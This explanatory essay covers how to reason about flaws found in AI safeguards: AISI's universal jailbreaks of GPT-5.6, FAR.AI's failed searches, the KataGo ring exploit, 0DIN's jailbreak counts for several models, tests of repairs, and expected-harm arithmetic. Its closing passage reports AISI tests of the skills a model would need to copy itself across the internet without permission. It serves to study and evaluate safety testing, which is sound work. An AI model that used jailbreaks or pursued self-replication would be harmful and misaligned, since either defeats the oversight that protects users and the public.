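Results for GPT-5.6 also depended on who was searching. According to the security vendor Penligent's account of OpenAI's disclosures, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the model's release, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which the model used software tools. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. FAR.AI's search in July found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results make sense if the safeguards stop common attacks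 but not a skilled team. FAR.AI's result is more relevant to a company worried about careless criminals, and AISI's to one worried about government hackers.

Failed searches are evidence too. Suppose each serious search has a 20 percent chance of finding an exploitable gap if the system has one. After five failed searches, someone who started at even odds should put the chance of a gap at about 25 percent. This assumes the searches are independent, but people tend to look in the same places.

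Two readers of Gleave and colleagues' article disagreed about whether people could have found the ring exploit without a computer. One thought that a group listing 1,000 possible weaknesses would probably include rings, and that 100 good players could test the whole list in ten weeks. The other replied that many players had used strong free programs for about six years without finding it, and that human reviewers often miss the same bugs in software, while automated searches find different ones. One such search had found a serious flaw in AMD processors by trying huge numbers of unusual inputs. The affected designs went back three or four years, and their makers had surely tested them carefully.

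The reply went a little too far, since people had noticed the ring weakness before the adversary used it. But they hadn't known how to use it to win, so the point about automated searches is still a good one. Ten failed searches by people with similar habits may provide little more evidence than one.

An obscure AI system may have no known flaws only because nobody has seriously attacked it. FAR.AI wrote in 2023 that it knew of no AI system doing a non-trivial job that had withstood a well-resourced attack. It divided defenses into those that attackers had broken and those that nobody had yet tried hard to break.

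### Which findings reach the news

Publicity is a poor guide to which models have the weakest safeguards. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) described tests by 0DIN, which runs a bug-bounty program for AI. On the day Fable 5 came out, 11 jailbreaks that 0DIN already knew about worked on it. The company counted 91 that worked on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Fable 5 had the fewest known jailbreaks of the three models, yet it was the one the government shut down over a jailbreak.

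That comparison probably makes Fable 5 look better than it should, because the shutdown cut 0DIN's tests short, and Hall expected the number to rise once the model returned. A count also weights trivial and serious jailbreaks equally, and 0DIN's business depends on people caring about jailbreaks. Even so, the drop from 91 to 11 is large, and readers could not have inferred it from the news.

Reporters had good reasons to write about Fable 5: it was new and very capable, and its shutdown was unprecedented. Those reasons have little to do with how weak its safeguards were. A tester who spends a week trying to break a model and fails rarely gives reporters a story. Someone who follows AI through the news will therefore hear about many successful attacks on famous models, few failed ones, and almost nothing about models that few people use.

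Secrecy can also hide the most serious findings. Researchers often give a developer time to fix a flaw before publishing it, and FAR.AI deliberately left some attacks out of its leaderboard. The public record may therefore overrepresent minor jailbreaks relative to dangerous ones. The best protection against both problems is a test whose organizers choose the models and attacks in advance and publish every result, including the failures.

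### Whether a repair removed the cause

After a repair, developers usually check that the old exploit no longer works. The check is worth doing, but passing it is only weak evidence that they have removed the cause. Suppose a repaired system passes 99 percent of the time if the cause is gone, and 95 percent of the time if the system has only learned to recognize the old attack. If both explanations were equally likely before the check, passing raises the chance that the cause is gone from 50 to 51 percent.

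A new attack designed for the repaired system is a much better test than repeating the original attack. If the new attack would succeed 90 percent of the time when the flaw's cause remains and 20 percent of the time when it is gone, a success raises the probability that the cause remains from 50 to 82 percent. In *Beyond the Board*, the retrained versions of KataGo withstood the original attack but were beaten by new ones.

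Image-recognition programs have shown the same problem in another form. The FAR.AI essay cites 2017 research on programs trained on slightly altered pictures, which became reliable only within a tiny range around each picture. Standard attacks failed within that range, so the programs looked secure, but altered pictures made to fool a different program still fooled them.

A repair may eventually work even after many have failed. People broke one code after another for decades, and the FAR.AI essay points out that an encryption standard introduced in 1975 was broken in 1999. Its replacement, adopted in 2001, still seems secure after years of attempts to break it. One reader of Gleave and colleagues' article speculated, from a rough comparison with image recognition, that programs like KataGo might be about a thousand times too small to be free of most such weaknesses.

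### What a Go program can show about general models

The more likely other kinds of AI are to share KataGo's problem, the more its flaw should raise estimates of gaps in them. Suppose someone initially thinks general models are 50 percent likely to have gaps. They also think there is a 40 percent chance that the same underlying cause determines whether KataGo and general models have gaps, and otherwise see no connection. If KataGo's defeat makes gaps in KataGo 90 percent likely, their estimate for general models should rise to 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 50, or 66 percent.

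FAR.AI had a good argument that flaws in Go programs are closely connected to flaws in other AI systems, since it had picked Go as an unusually hard target. A Go program is built solely to beat opponents, whereas a chatbot's makers care about many things besides resisting attacks. If even Go programs have flaws, systems with less protection probably do too. Gleave made a related point on the podcast, saying that even if researchers managed to make a Go program really hard to attack, this would be "not much consolation" to people trying to secure general models.

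However, the ring flaw depends on a shape that almost never appears in KataGo's training games, while a language model trains on a far wider range of material.

By late 2026 this argument mattered less, because people had tested general models directly. AISI's universal jailbreaks are much better evidence about language models than any result from Go.

The reverse inference, from a jailbreak to a model's ability, is even weaker because Davies reported little connection between models' scientific ability and their resistance to attack.

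### From probability to harm

None of these probabilities is an estimate of danger until someone adds what a failure would cost. *Summary of ML Safety Course* breaks risk into parts, using flu as an example. The danger to a person depends on how common and severe the virus is, how often they meet people who carry it, and how vulnerable age or poor health makes them. A simple version for AI systems is:

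expected harm = chance of use × chance of failure × cost of failure

Suppose a bank is deciding whether to let a trading program run unsupervised for a year. An analyst estimates a 50 percent chance that the bank will do it, a 1 percent chance that the program will then fail badly, and a loss of $100 million if it fails. The expected harm is $500,000. Then researchers find a flaw in the program, and the analyst raises the chance of failure to 5 percent. The bank becomes more cautious, so the chance that it will let the program run unsupervised falls to 30 percent. The expected harm is now $1.5 million.

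The analyst is right to lower their estimate of the program's capability and to fear it more. The danger would fall only if the bank became much more cautious. With a 5 percent chance of failure, the expected harm would be less than the original $500,000 only if the bank's chance of using the program fell below 10 percent.

The same formula applies to misuse. The chance of use becomes the chance that someone tries to misuse a model, the chance of failure becomes the chance that they get past its safeguards, and the harm from a failure becomes the extra harm the model lets them do.

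| Illustrative case | Chance of use | Chance of failure | Cost of failure | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading program, no known flaw | 50% | 1% | $100 million | $500,000 |
| Flaw found, bank slightly more cautious | 30% | 5% | $100 million | $1.5 million |
| Flaw found, bank much more cautious | 5% | 5% | $100 million | $250,000 |
| Weak model with poor safeguards | 20% | 90% | $1 million | $180,000 |
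| Powerful model with good safeguards | 20% | 10% | $100 million | $2 million |

In this example, the powerful model is about 11 times as dangerous as the weak one, even though its safeguards are one-ninth as likely to fail. AISI needed six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder, while people needed only a few minutes to jailbreak ChatGPT in 2022. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak was similarly more worrying, because that model could carry out much more of a real cyberattack.

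Finding a flaw doesn't change the system, so the bank's program was as likely to fail the day before the discovery as the day after, and the analyst's first estimate was too low. Publishing an exploit can raise the real chance of failure, because more people then know how to cause one, but it also lets users protect themselves. In its notes on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic cites a long-standing view among security specialists that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. That view assumes that defenders can fix the problem once they learn of it, so it fits ordinary software better than open-weight models.

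### When a flaw should reduce fear

A flaw justifies a lower estimate of danger when the harm depends on the skill that failed. Suppose an AI system must complete all ten steps of a plan to cause harm. If it succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time, it will complete the whole plan about 60 percent of the time. If testers discover that it actually succeeds at each step only 80 percent of the time, its estimated chance of completing the plan falls to about 11 percent.

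This argument works only if a mistake ends the plan. If the system can notice a failed step and retry it once, an 80 percent chance of success at each step becomes 96 percent, and the system will complete the plan about 66 percent of the time. A flaw is therefore more reassuring when the system can't detect its own errors, or when an error would alert people who could stop it. It is less reassuring when the system can work in private and repeat its attempts, as a hacker's AI agent often can on a copy of the target's software.

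KataGo's ring flaw doesn't justify a lower estimate of danger, since no dangerous plan depends on counting liberties. A jailbreak doesn't justify one either, because the model still has all the skills that an attacker wants. A poor score on a test of dangerous skills is the right kind of evidence for a lower estimate, as long as the score reflects the model's full ability.

One example comes from AISI, which tests whether models have the skills they would need to copy themselves across the internet without permission. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models were good at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep running there. Because a model would need all of these skills to spread, its weakness at the later stages was a good reason to be less worried about that danger at the time. But AISI also found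 that several of the skills were improving, and this reason will no longer hold once newer models can complete the later stages.
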